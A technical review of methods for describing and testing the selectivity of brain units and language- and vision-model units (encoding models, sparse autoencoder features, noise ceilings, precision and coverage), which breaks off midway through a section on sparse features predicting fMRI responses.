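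Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, cut a pool of 606 questions to 35, which predicted brain responses 12% better than LLaMA's activations on average. *Open reviews* (2026), a reviewer's comments on the study, generally accepts the results but disputes their strength. The advantage over LLaMA did not hold in every participant, and LLaMA had received only ten words of context. The percentages also make small differences look large. By the reviewer's reading, a reported 43% gain was a rise in correlation from about 0.015 to 0.025. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, the questions did well when combined with sound features but were among the weakest models on their own.

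Yes-or-no answers also don't record how strongly a property applies. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open language models rate words from 0 to 6 on 65 properties, such as brightness, movement and pleasantness, and averaged the ratings. The properties come from a list that neuroscientists published in 2016. The models also received the preceding words, so "knife" could get different ratings in a sentence about a wound than in one about vegetables.

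To check the models' ratings, 921 people judged 323 pairs of a word and a property. Their ratings averaged 3.23 for words alone, 4.23 in sentences written to strengthen the property and 2.67 in sentences written to weaken it. The models' ratings averaged 2.18, 3.54 and 1.58, so they shifted in the same directions but were lower in all three cases. Their correlations with the human averages were 75–81% of the noise ceiling. In fMRI data from seven people, the models' ratings predicted responses about as well overall as the 35 questions did, and better in the angular gyrus, an area involved in combining word meanings. Contextual activations from a language model predicted responses better than the ratings did. Kolling and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of 65 properties may miss aspects of meaning.

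Questions can also serve as a common yardstick for a model and a brain. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) first measures how much brain variance the answers to questions about meaning explain beyond sound, phonetics and grammar. It then repeats the measurement with a speech model's activations added:

shared = [R²(N + Q) − R²(N)] − [R²(N + M + Q) − R²(N + M)]

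N stands for the features unrelated to meaning, Q for the question answers and M for the speech model's activations. If the answers add 0.05 when the activations are left out but only 0.02 when they are included, the 0.03 difference reflects information about meaning that the model also carries. This shared part grew with the size of the speech model and the length of context. This is good evidence that the brain and the model carry some of the same information, but it doesn't match individual voxels to individual units.

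### A grammar for descriptions

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to make descriptions of language-model features more uniform by writing them in a small formal language. Its basic terms are *symbols*, which match an exact string; *lexemes*, which match the forms of a word; and *fields*, which match a category of meaning. The symbol "color" matches only "color", the lexeme also matches "coloring", and the field matches "red" and "blue". Further rules restrict a term to a context, put terms in sequence, offer alternatives or make a term optional. A feature for times such as "9 p.m." is written as `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

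Boggust and colleagues described 100 SAE features per layer in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 and found that the structured descriptions were about as accurate as free text. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters versus 55 and 139 for two free-text methods. To test consistency, the researchers described the same GPT-2 features five times each from different samples of text. The structured descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the free-text methods. This comparison is somewhat unfair to free text, because two sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word. Even the structured method's 33.6% is too low to find matching units by searching for identical entries.

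People could use the language with little training. After reading a description, 24 AI experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. They did as well or better with the structured version for 9 of 12 features, but its brevity sometimes hurt their results. After reading "Field: days of the week", many wrote just "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences.

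Boggust and colleagues built the language by surveying thousands of features in language models, so its terms suit text. Images would need terms for position, angle and size. Even for language, some terms are no use for describing brain scans. For example, a model can distinguish "Fruit" from "fruit", but a person listening to a story can't hear the capital letter.

### A dictionary built from brain activity

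In *BrainExplore*, the list of concepts came from brain data. The researchers used fMRI responses from eight people who each saw about 10,000 photographs, plus predicted responses to about 120,000 more. They divided visual cortex into 19 regions and followed five steps:

1. Decompose each region's responses into patterns of voxel activity, without using any information about the images.
2. For a pattern, take the six measured and ten predicted responses in which it was strongest. Caption the 16 photographs with one model and have another propose phrases that fit at least half of them.
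3. Do this for more than 10,000 patterns whose top photographs resembled one another, then merge phrases with similar meanings. This left about 1,300 concepts.
4. Label every photograph for every concept. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, picks 300 candidates per photograph, a second model marks each true or false, and a stricter second pass checks the ones marked true.
5. Score every pattern against every concept.

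The alignment score comes from the top 0.2% of photographs for a pattern:

score = ½ (c · k₁/N₁ + c · k₂/N₂)

N₁ is the number of top photographs with measured responses, and k₁ is how many of them are labeled with the concept. N₂ and k₂ are the same counts for predicted responses. The factor c, at most 2, raises the score of rare concepts. If c is 1 and "surfing" applies to 60% of the measured set and 80% of the predicted set, the score is 0.7.

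The researchers used half of the photographs to pair patterns with concepts and the other half to score the pairs. The table gives the number of concepts that matched at least one pattern, averaged across people.

| Method | Measured data only, above 0.5 | With predicted data, above 0.5 | With predicted data, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 | 15 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 20 | 78 | 11 |
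| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 19 | 61 | 10 |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | 11 | 207 | 34 |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | 104 | 219 | 51 |
| SAEs and ICA together | 105 | 250 | 58 |

PCA and NMF matched fewer concepts than single voxels in every column, and ICA matched more only when predicted data were added, so the advantage that Klindt and colleagues found for clusters doesn't extend to every way of combining voxels. SAEs matched more concepts than single voxels in every column. The evidence for choosing SAEs over ICA, which looks for patterns that vary independently of one another, is weaker. SAEs did much better than ICA when only measured data were available, but with predicted data, the gap between 219 and 207 concepts is smaller than the standard error of either figure. SAEs also produce far more patterns, which gives them more chances to match. In the first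 participant, 15,748 distinct SAE patterns passed the 0.5 threshold and covered 231 concepts, while 305 ICA patterns covered 244.

For a rare concept with c at 2, a score of 0.5 also requires only a quarter of the top photographs to carry the label. And 0.2% of half the measured photographs is only about ten images, so one or two labels can change that part of the score considerably. The 219 concepts also overlap, so they don't represent 219 separate kinds of selectivity. A single photograph of a surfer carries the labels "surfing", "surfer", "surfboard", "waves" and "foam", and a pattern that responds to such photographs could match all five.

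The results reflected the known specialities of brain regions. For example, average activity in place areas matched indoor and outdoor scenes, and average activity in a face area matched people and faces. Agreement between people is harder to judge. For one face area, the lists of concepts in two people overlapped by 73% on average, but this was not significantly more than when the researchers assigned regions at random. Much of the overlap may come from concepts that appear throughout visual cortex.

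### Features missing from the dictionary

With SAEs and ICA combined, about 19% of the dictionary matched a pattern somewhere in visual cortex. The share was 18.8% in the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies and actions, but only 1.8% in V1. The V1 share is low because the dictionary has few terms for what V1 cells respond to. It doesn't show that V1 is nearly impossible to interpret, since a Gabor function describes many of its cells well.

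The instructions to the models explain much of this. The captioning prompt covered objects, room type, main colours, activities, body postures, food and the location of the main object, with shapes included only when clearly visible. It did not cover edge angle, stripe width or contrast. The next prompt allowed only short phrases and used pizza and skateboarders as examples. During labelling, a colour counted only if it dominated a large part of the picture. Fine visual detail was therefore unlikely to survive all three stages.

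The photographs narrow the vocabulary further because they come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A pattern that responds best to something rare in such scenes would get the name of the nearest common thing. The filter in step 3 favours patterns that fit categories people write about in captions, because it used CLIP to judge which sets of photographs looked alike. True-or-false labels also can't record that one edge is more curved than another. SAE patterns have no negative strengths, so the dictionary leaves out what suppresses them. For single voxels and PCA, the researchers avoided this problem by treating each component and its reverse as two patterns.

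A researcher could also apply the last two steps to an image classifier, by running the labelled photographs through it and scoring its units in the same way. But all the phrases came from patterns in human fMRI data, so the dictionary would have no entry for a feature found only in the classifier. A fairer dictionary would collect candidate phrases from both systems before merging them.

### What a shared vocabulary needs

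Neither field has an agreed standard for such a vocabulary, but the cases above suggest several requirements. One is that the terms must apply to the inputs both systems receive. A term for capital letters fails if one of the systems is a person listening to speech. If researchers keep the term, the model will seem to have a selectivity that the brain lacks, even though nobody could have tested the brain for it using speech.

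A description also has to predict responses to stimuli that weren't used to write it. An equation or a weighted set of questions predicts a numerical response to every new stimulus, whereas the label "arch" implies only that arches should evoke stronger responses than other images.

Those predictions need to cover the whole range of responses. Most of the V4 neurons with good digital twins fire steadily enough for images to suppress them, so a vocabulary without negative terms would miss part of their selectivity. SCRIBE's ratings and the negative weights in question models show that words can describe both the degree of a response and its suppression.

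How precise the terms must be depends on how similar the other units' preferences are. Suppose a second curve unit prefers an arch tilted by 20 degrees. An upright arch produces a response of 10 in the first unit and about 6 in the second, and "arch" describes both. Using the same term for both would hide differences in preferred orientation like those among InceptionV1's curve detectors. For a voxel that pools many such units, though, the extra precision might be pointless.

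Finally, each description should include a score and the range of stimuli used to calculate it. An entry for the hypothetical curve unit might read: "This unit responds most strongly to a smooth edge shaped like the top of a circle. Its response halves when the edge is tilted 24 degrees either way and is suppressed when the edge is upside down. Predictions from this description have a correlation of 0.7 with the unit's responses to 5,000 new photographs. The unit was tested only on still grey images." An entry for a V4 neuron could use the same format, with a noise ceiling next to the correlation.

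This entry mixes numbers and words, which seems the most promising approach. Angle, size and pitch have natural scales, so numbers suit them. Ratings or carefully worded questions are more practical for food or social interaction. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) starts from features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of words, though people still need to interpret those features.

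### Do the categories belong to the describer?

All the verbal formats share a weakness. People, or models trained on what people write, supply the words for both systems, so two units may get the same description because of how they were described rather than because they respond to similar things.

Suppose a brain unit responds to warm colours and a network unit responds to glossy surfaces. Food in everyday photographs is often both warm-coloured and glossy. If the vocabulary includes "food" but has no terms for warm colours or glossiness, both units will be labelled "food", and both labels will pass a test on new everyday photographs.

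*Open reviews* makes the related objection that the 35 questions are convenient for the experimenter but not necessarily the brain's own categories. Some voxels may track whether a story describes a journey even though the word "journey" doesn't explain what they do. The reviewer adds that other combinations of the same answers would predict equally well. Let p be 1 when the text mentions a place and j be 1 when it mentions a journey. If a voxel's response is 3p + j, it is also 2(p + j) + (p − j). The first version suggests that the voxel responds mainly to places, and the second that it responds mainly to places and journeys together. Both versions make identical predictions, so the recordings can't show which is right.

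The best reply is that a description in words can still turn out to be wrong. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), Antonello, Singh and colleagues wrote short explanations for 51 voxels in three people, had a language model write stories around them, and scanned the same people again. In 41 of the voxels, the response was higher during the paragraphs meant to drive it than during the others. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels.

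Describing responses in words can also lead to results that researchers would probably not have imposed themselves. Antonello and colleagues studied three brain areas that all respond to places, and their first explanations drove all three. They then looked for phrases that would drive one area and suppress the other two. "Location names" worked for the retrosplenial cortex. The phrase that worked for the parahippocampal place area was, unexpectedly, "unappetizing foods". The phrase for the occipital place area, about spatial positions and directions, still drove all three.

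Singh, Antonello and colleagues ran a similar check on their questions in one person. Across the cortex, the question weights had an average correlation of only 0.16 with responses to new stories written around each question. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the average was 0.43, though the result was significant for just 8 of the 35 questions.

The reply answers the charge that such descriptions are empty, since we would not expect an invented category to predict responses to new stories. But it does not show that the brain itself uses the category. Antonello and colleagues treat their explanations as partial and accept that other features might drive the same voxel. In the food example, a matte red blanket and a glossy blue car would immediately distinguish the two units, but a researcher would have to suspect that colour and gloss mattered before thinking to show them.

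## Testing a description to the same standard in both systems

The matte red blanket and the glossy blue car make a strong test because the two rival descriptions predict different responses to them. Most published tests are weaker. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | The description fails if | AI | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent top examples | The strongest stimuli have nothing in common | Routine | Routine |
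| Prediction of held-out responses | It can't pick out which unseen stimuli drive the unit | Routine | Routine for encoding models, less so for descriptions in words |
| New stimuli in silico | Stimuli made from it don't drive the network unit, or the model of a brain unit | Common | Increasingly common |
| New stimuli in vivo | Stimuli made from it don't drive the living neuron or voxel | Doesn't apply | Uncommon |
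| Stimuli that separate rival descriptions | A rival predicts the responses better | Uncommon | Uncommon |

The prediction test has become a standard way to score descriptions in AI research. In the 20-example test from *Sparse Transformer*, guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in the sparse network averaged 0.866, while those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well averaged 0.605. Neuroscientists also routinely predict held-out responses, but usually with an encoding model rather than a sentence.

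Testing a description on newly generated stimuli can mean different things in the two fields. Text generated from a description goes straight into the language model, so this tests the real unit. Showing a generated picture to a digital twin tests only a model of the neuron, and Lad and colleagues ran their percentile test only this way. An equivalent test for a neuron would measure its response in a living brain.

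Weaker tests are still needed alongside a stronger one. Generated stimuli show how the unit responds when the description applies, but they leave out everything else that might drive it. Held-out natural stimuli can reveal some of those other drivers.

### Stories written for single voxels

Antonello and colleagues tested descriptions from an encoding model in a second brain scan, a method they call generative causal testing. They point out that earlier studies tended either to describe brain regions without a follow-up experiment or to create stimuli that drove the brain without explaining why they worked.

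They started with three people who had listened to 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. For each voxel, they fitted encoding models using the activations of two language models, LLaMA and OPT. They then chose 500 varied voxels per person from those with a prediction correlation above 0.15 and used the SASC procedure, now with GPT-4, to write a short explanation of each one.

Only 17 voxels per person were tested in the second scan. The researchers took the 40 voxels for which the LLaMA and OPT models gave the most similar predictions of which phrases would drive the response, then picked by hand 17 with different explanations. GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one explanation. The participants had heard the original stories but read these on a screen, at about the pace of speech, so a voxel that responded only to some property of the sound would probably have failed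 the test.

The score for a voxel was its average response during its own paragraph minus its average response during all the others. The other paragraphs are a good baseline because GPT-4 wrote them too, as part of the same stories, so any general effect of machine-written prose should largely cancel out. Lad and colleagues' test had no such control.

Responses rose in 41 of the 51 voxels, and the average change across all 51 was an increase of 0.198 standard deviations. The effect was statistically significant in each person, but individual voxels varied a lot. In the participant who read the most stories, the "measurements" voxel rose by 0.79 and the "food preparation" voxel by 0.60, but the "surprise" voxel fell by 0.14.

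A rise of 0.198 sounds small, so the researchers estimated how large it could have been. Their *driving ceiling* is

ceiling = c × p

where p is the rise that the encoding model predicts and c is the model's accuracy after correcting for noise. For the "locations" voxel, p was 1.08 and c was 0.83, so the ceiling was 0.90. The observed rise was 0.46, about half of that. The typical range of 0.4 to 0.7 comes from the same calculation.

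The estimate depends on where the researchers cut off the encoding model's predictions, which sometimes fell far outside the range of real fMRI signals. In the participant with the most stories, the average rise was 49% of the ceiling with a cut-off of two standard deviations, but 32% with a cut-off of four. The explanations clearly worked, but it is hard to say how close they came to the best possible result.

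The stories don't seem to explain the failures, since their paragraphs matched the explanations and drove the encoding models as intended. Tests were most likely to succeed for voxels where the LLaMA and OPT models agreed, which suggests that when a test failed, the encoding model had learned something that wasn't true of the voxel.

The researchers had already selected voxels for this kind of agreement, so 41 out of 51 isn't an estimate for language-responsive voxels in general. In a later experiment, success varied widely between two people. Antonello and colleagues divided each person's prefrontal cortex into small candidate regions and kept those with stable explanations. Stories then significantly drove 47 of 73 regions in one person but only 21 of 128 in the other.

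### Separating descriptions that both work

The three place-selective areas were the method's hardest test because the first stories written for each area had driven all three. The researchers then wrote new stories to single out one area at a time, and they also controlled what the stories left out. The story for the retrosplenial cortex included location names but no directions, which helps separate the two because they often occur together in ordinary speech.

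This worked for the retrosplenial cortex and the parahippocampal place area, but not for the occipital place area. A researcher who stopped after the first set of stories would have had three successful descriptions and no evidence that the areas differed.

A search for a story that drives one brain area while suppressing others can fail even when the areas differ. It failed for the occipital place area, although the location-name stories had already distinguished that area from the retrosplenial cortex. Antonello and colleagues also searched the language network, a set of regions that respond strongly to language. In two people, they found no story that would drive one of five such regions while suppressing the average of the others, and they treat this as strong support for the claim that the regions have the same function. The result is useful evidence, but to judge how strong it is, I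 would need to know how often the search finds differences that researchers have planted or confirmed in some other way.

Antonello and colleagues are more cautious about successful explanations. They warn that another encoding model could produce a different, equally valid explanation, and that success doesn't rule out other features that drive the same voxel. Their own data support the warning. Models that used only the best yes-or-no question for each voxel had an average correlation of 0.056 with its responses, compared with 0.104 for the full models. When the researchers wrote stories around two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one explanation worked.

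One voxel had the explanation "birthdays". Its response rose by 0.26 during the paragraph about birthdays, slightly more than its estimated ceiling of 0.21, so the explanation passed the test. Yet the researchers doubt that the cortex has an area for birthdays and suggest that the voxel may respond to social gatherings. Stories about a wedding and about someone spending a birthday alone would help show which description is right.

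### Correcting for noise

Suppose a description predicts a voxel's responses with a correlation of 0.30, and the best possible correlation, given the noise, is 0.50. The usual correction is

normalised correlation = measured correlation ÷ highest possible correlation

which gives 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. An artificial unit that gives the same response every time has a ceiling of 1, so a description with a correlation of 0.60 keeps its score. The two descriptions are equally good by this measure, although one raw score is twice the other.

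This kind of correction is common in brain research. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) estimates the ceiling from ten repeats of one story. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) divides by a ceiling when predicting voxels and sets it to 1 when predicting model units, because a model always responds the same way to the same input.

Unfortunately, researchers use "noise ceiling" for two different quantities. One is the highest possible correlation, as above. The other is the share of a voxel's variance that comes from the stimulus. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) shows how they are related:

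highest possible correlation = √(share of variance from the stimulus)

If the 0.50 in the example were a share of variance, the highest possible correlation would be 0.71 and the corrected score would be 0.42 instead of 0.60. Researchers can also confuse correlation with share of variance when interpreting a score. *TRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, has a normalised correlation of 0.54, which the paper describes as 54% of the explainable variance. A correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance, so the true figure is closer to 30%.

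The ceiling also depends on how many repeats the researcher averages. If a voxel has a ceiling of 0.50 for a single showing, a quarter of its variance comes from the stimulus. Averaging three showings cuts the noise variance from 0.75 to 0.25, which raises the stimulus's share to half and the ceiling to 0.71. Dividing a score from single showings by a ceiling from averaged ones would make the description look worse than it is.

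The ceiling is itself an estimate. *The shuffle estimator for explainable variance in fMRI experiments* (2014) warns that fMRI noise is correlated over time, and that ignoring this makes the explainable variance look too large. The corrected score would then be too low. If the ceiling is instead estimated too low, the corrected score can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. Two of Antonello and colleagues' voxels had noise-corrected accuracies of 1.17 and 1.22. Both had very low reliability, and dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies any error.

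For this reason, a comparison should give the raw score and the ceiling as well as the corrected score. Another option is to add noise to the artificial unit until its ceiling is also 0.50. A description that scored 0.60 should then score about 0.30. Adding noise takes more work than dividing by the ceiling, but it also suits tests that have no standard correction, such as counting how many images pass a percentile.

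### The best of ten images

A random image has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile of a unit's responses. If a researcher tries ten independent random images and keeps the best, the chance that it passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

So a useless description would appear to work for 40% of units. The simplest fix is to give the control images the same number of attempts. A researcher could instead require at least half of the ten images to pass, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 units.

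If a researcher tries hundreds of phrases on one set of responses and picks the one that scores highest, part of that phrase's score will probably be due to luck. This matters for methods such as *BrainExplore*, which automatically picks the best-matching concept for each pattern and gives it an alignment score. Researchers should score the chosen description on responses that weren't used to choose it.

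The choice of units matters too. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of units and judged whether each would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages and had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activations. However, the researchers drew the 30 units from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The result shows that people can use the best descriptions, but it provides little evidence about typical ones.

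With thousands of units, some will look meaningful by chance. If a researcher tested 10,000 SAE features for a link to sentiment at the usual 5% level, about 500 would pass even if none had one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) estimates how much apparent success to expect from chance by testing artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals but no link of their own to the labels. Of the 512 most active features in a small language model, 129 passed a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%.

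Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, since a feature might miss the threshold because its link to sentiment is weak or it represents something else. But the basic point also holds for the brain, where a scan can include tens of thousands of voxels. Researchers should report how many units they started with and how many they dropped at each stage, and apply the same selection rule to both systems.

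### A dog unit that mostly responds to other things

Suppose a collection of 100,000 images includes 1,000 pictures of dogs. A unit responds strongly to 900 of the dog pictures (90%) and to 9,100 of the other 99,000 images (about 9%). The description "dogs" will therefore pass almost any test that compares dogs with random pictures.

But the unit has 10,000 strong responses in total, and only 900 of them (9%) are to dogs. The description doesn't explain the other 91%.

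Two scores are needed here. The *hit rate* is the share of stimuli fitting the description that drive the unit, in this case 90%. The *coverage* is the share of the unit's strong responses that the description accounts for, in this case 9%. AI papers often call them precision and recall, and combine them as

F1 = 2 × hit rate × coverage ÷ (hit rate + coverage)

The dog description has an F1 of 0.16, which reflects how little of the unit's behaviour it explains.

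Looking at only the strongest examples can hide low coverage, since a unit's top 15 might all be dogs even if it responds more weakly to other things. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the easiest features to interpret stayed easy to interpret across their whole range of activations. For the others, accuracy fell more sharply between the strongest examples and the weakest. A test should therefore sample strong, moderate and weak responses.

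Generative causal testing measures something like the hit rate. It shows that stories about food preparation drive a voxel, but not what share of the voxel's strong responses involve food. A researcher could estimate that share from the original 20 hours of recordings, without another scan, by counting how many of the voxel's strongest 5% of responses followed a passage about food. Noise would cause some of those peaks, so even a perfect description would not reach 100%. The stories that participants heard several times would give a less noisy estimate.

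### How high scores misled AI researchers

Coverage was already a problem for the GPT-4 explanations that OpenAI published in 2023. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences that fitted each explanation and searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron. On average, the hit rate was 64%, coverage was 50% and F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in one test sentence.

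Within this high-scoring group, the original scores were almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1). Huang and colleagues illustrate why with the example of a neuron that activates only for "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have only about a 0.05% chance of exposing the mistake, so the description could get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

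*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses two sanity checks to test scores for this kind of failure. Both start with a correct description and a list of the inputs it applies to. The missing-labels check randomly removes about half of those inputs from the list, as if the description had become too narrow. The extra-labels check adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the description had become too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

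Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either). Coverage alone failed because "animal" covers everything that "pet" does. But correlation failed the extra-labels check when half of the inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, which is the sampling method behind OpenAI's score.

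The difference between average responses to labelled and unlabelled images also failed, which matters for brain research. Suppose a unit responds equally to all 1,000 dogs in the collection, and a researcher labels only 500 of them as dogs. The average response to the labelled dogs stays the same. The 500 unlabelled dogs are grouped with the 99,000 images of other things and barely change that group's average. The score is therefore almost the same, even though the label now misses half the dogs.

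Antonello and colleagues' driving score is a difference of this kind, so it is poor at detecting when a description is too narrow. It may have missed this problem with "birthdays". Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based on generated stimuli generally favour narrow descriptions, because the researcher knows which stimuli came from the description but not which others also fit it.

### Features that miss similar examples

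Another problem is that a unit may respond less consistently than its top examples suggest. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that activated an SAE feature and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. The language model never saw a description of the feature, so bad wording could not cause a low score.

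One study tested 2,061 features from a very large sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the model Gemma 2. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages used to test them, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. A description of such a feature could fit every known example and still fail to predict whether the feature activates on a new one.

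The new passages might have failed to activate a feature because they were not similar enough to its known examples. To check this, people compared passages with the known examples without being told where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the known examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. This is good evidence that the failures were due to the features rather than to poorly matched passages.

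The way SAEs divide up concepts could explain some of these gaps. An SAE might have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra. The sparsity penalty discourages activating both on a passage about algebra, so only the algebra feature activates. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, although their filtering excluded 79% of the features in the largest ones and may have favoured simple features.

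Researchers could run the same test on a neuron by generating pictures similar to the images it responds to most strongly, without describing them in words. A digital twin could screen the pictures, but only a recording from the real neuron would show whether it had the same gaps.

### Scores that barely depend on the description

Some tests can be passed without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a test in which a language model reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit a feature's description. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site had trimmed most of the activating passages so that the token with the strongest activation was in the centre.

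Chen wrote a rule that answered "yes" whenever the central token was marked. Its accuracy, averaged over activating and non-activating passages, was 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages had instead been at random positions, the rule would have scored about 0.880, still higher than the language models' average.

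This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, or that the published rankings of features are wrong. For 49 features, Chen compared one model's scores on the Neuronpedia passages with its scores on passages cut at random positions. The two rankings were fairly similar, though the scores were lower on the random cuts. On those passages, the model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right descriptions, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions between features. A shuffled control is easy to run and shows directly how much of a score comes from the description. Antonello and colleagues' baseline serves a similar purpose for voxels.

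Even an accurate description of a feature may be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with randomised weights. In many cases, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well on these metrics as those from trained models. Many of the features from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. Such a feature is easy to describe correctly, but it can exist in a network that has learned nothing.

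In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead. SAEs with parts fixed at random values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while reconstructing about 71% of the variance. A good interpretability score is therefore much stronger evidence that an SAE feature's description is accurate than that the feature is the right unit to describe.

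Scores for individual features can also change from one run to the next. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated several tests with different random examples from the same text. The average scores were fairly stable, but in three of the four tests the ten highest-scoring features in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. A difference between two groups of units may still be detectable despite this noise, but showing that one particular neuron has a better description than one particular SAE feature requires repeated runs.

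### The minimum set of scores

The table lists the scores a comparison should report. Both columns should use the same stimuli and the same definition of a strong response, such as the top 5% of responses. If stimuli can also suppress a unit, the table should show the hit rate and coverage separately for each end of the unit's response range.

| Score | Brain unit | Network unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Correlation on held-out stimuli, the ceiling as a correlation, the number of repeats and the corrected score | Correlation on the same stimuli, with a ceiling of 1 if responses never vary |
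| Hit rate and coverage | Both, from natural stimuli across the full range of responses | The same |
| New stimuli | Typical result as well as the best one, with in silico and in vivo results kept apart | Typical and best results from the network itself |
| Controls | Stimuli made from other units' descriptions, with the same number of attempts | The same, plus a rule that ignores the description and a randomised network |
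| Rival description | Result on stimuli for which the best rival predicts a different response | The same |
| Selection | Number of units recorded, described, tested and passed | The same, with the same selection rule |
| Stability | Agreement between encoding models and between repeated runs | Agreement between repeated runs with new examples |

Few studies today could provide an entry for every row. The in vivo entry will often be blank for a brain unit, and it should stay blank if the only evidence comes from a digital twin. Coverage is much easier to add, because researchers can usually calculate it from responses they have already recorded.

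## Learning features common to brain and model

To compare a brain unit with a network unit through their descriptions, a researcher still has to decide whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. This can go wrong, as with the warm-colour unit and the gloss unit that were both described as "food". Alternatively, the researcher can learn one set of features, express both systems in terms of it, and only then describe the features in words. If the set has separate features for warm colours and gloss, the two "food" units will get different weights.

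Researchers have built a shared set of features in three ways. Some train an SAE on a network and use its features to predict brain responses. Others train the SAE on brain recordings, or on a model of a brain. The most symmetrical method is to train a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs both brain responses and network activations from a single list of feature strengths.

### How mixing hides a match

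A brain and a network could represent the same features but spread them differently over their units. If one unit responds only to cats and another responds equally to cats, cars and boats, their responses will correlate at 1/√3, or 0.58, provided the three features vary independently and by the same amount. Two units that each mix two features and share one will correlate at 0.5. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) use this arithmetic to argue that superposition makes matching scores too low, even for systems with identical features.

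They tested the idea on toy networks that compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, training each size twice from different random starts. The two 32-neuron networks both represented nearly all the features but mixed them differently, so few neurons in one had a close match in the other. Comparing SAE features instead of neurons raised the matching score sharply for the 16- and 32-neuron networks. It lowered the score for the 8-neuron networks, which shared fewer features.

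Longon and colleagues then predicted fMRI responses in people's higher visual areas from two image classifiers. Replacing the classifiers' neurons with SAE features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer in one participant, and three others showed a similar pattern. They used an SAE only on the network because a regression can recombine clean features to fit a voxel, and because they considered the fMRI data too limited to train a reliable SAE on the brain.

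Superposition predicts this gain, but other explanations could also account for it. An SAE gives the regression many more predictors and adds a nonlinear step, so it could help by building new features rather than recovering ones the network already had. Longon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### Eighteen features per voxel

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, by Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), takes the same approach to language. Eight people each heard 200 varied sentences three times in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than the usual 3-tesla machines. The researchers gave the same sentences to Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, and recorded the 2,304 numbers in its residual stream at layer 12.

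An existing *Matryoshka* SAE converted these numbers into about 32,000 feature strengths, which the researchers averaged over the tokens in each sentence. The features of a Matryoshka SAE come in five nested groups. The first 128 features have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and each later group adds finer detail. The researchers also included each sentence's *surprisal*, a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process. Surprisal is the average of −log p over the sentence's tokens, where p is the probability that Gemma gave each token.

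For each voxel, one regression picked a small set of features, 18 on average, and another fitted their weights. On new sentences, these features predicted the voxel's response nearly as well as the full 2,304 numbers.

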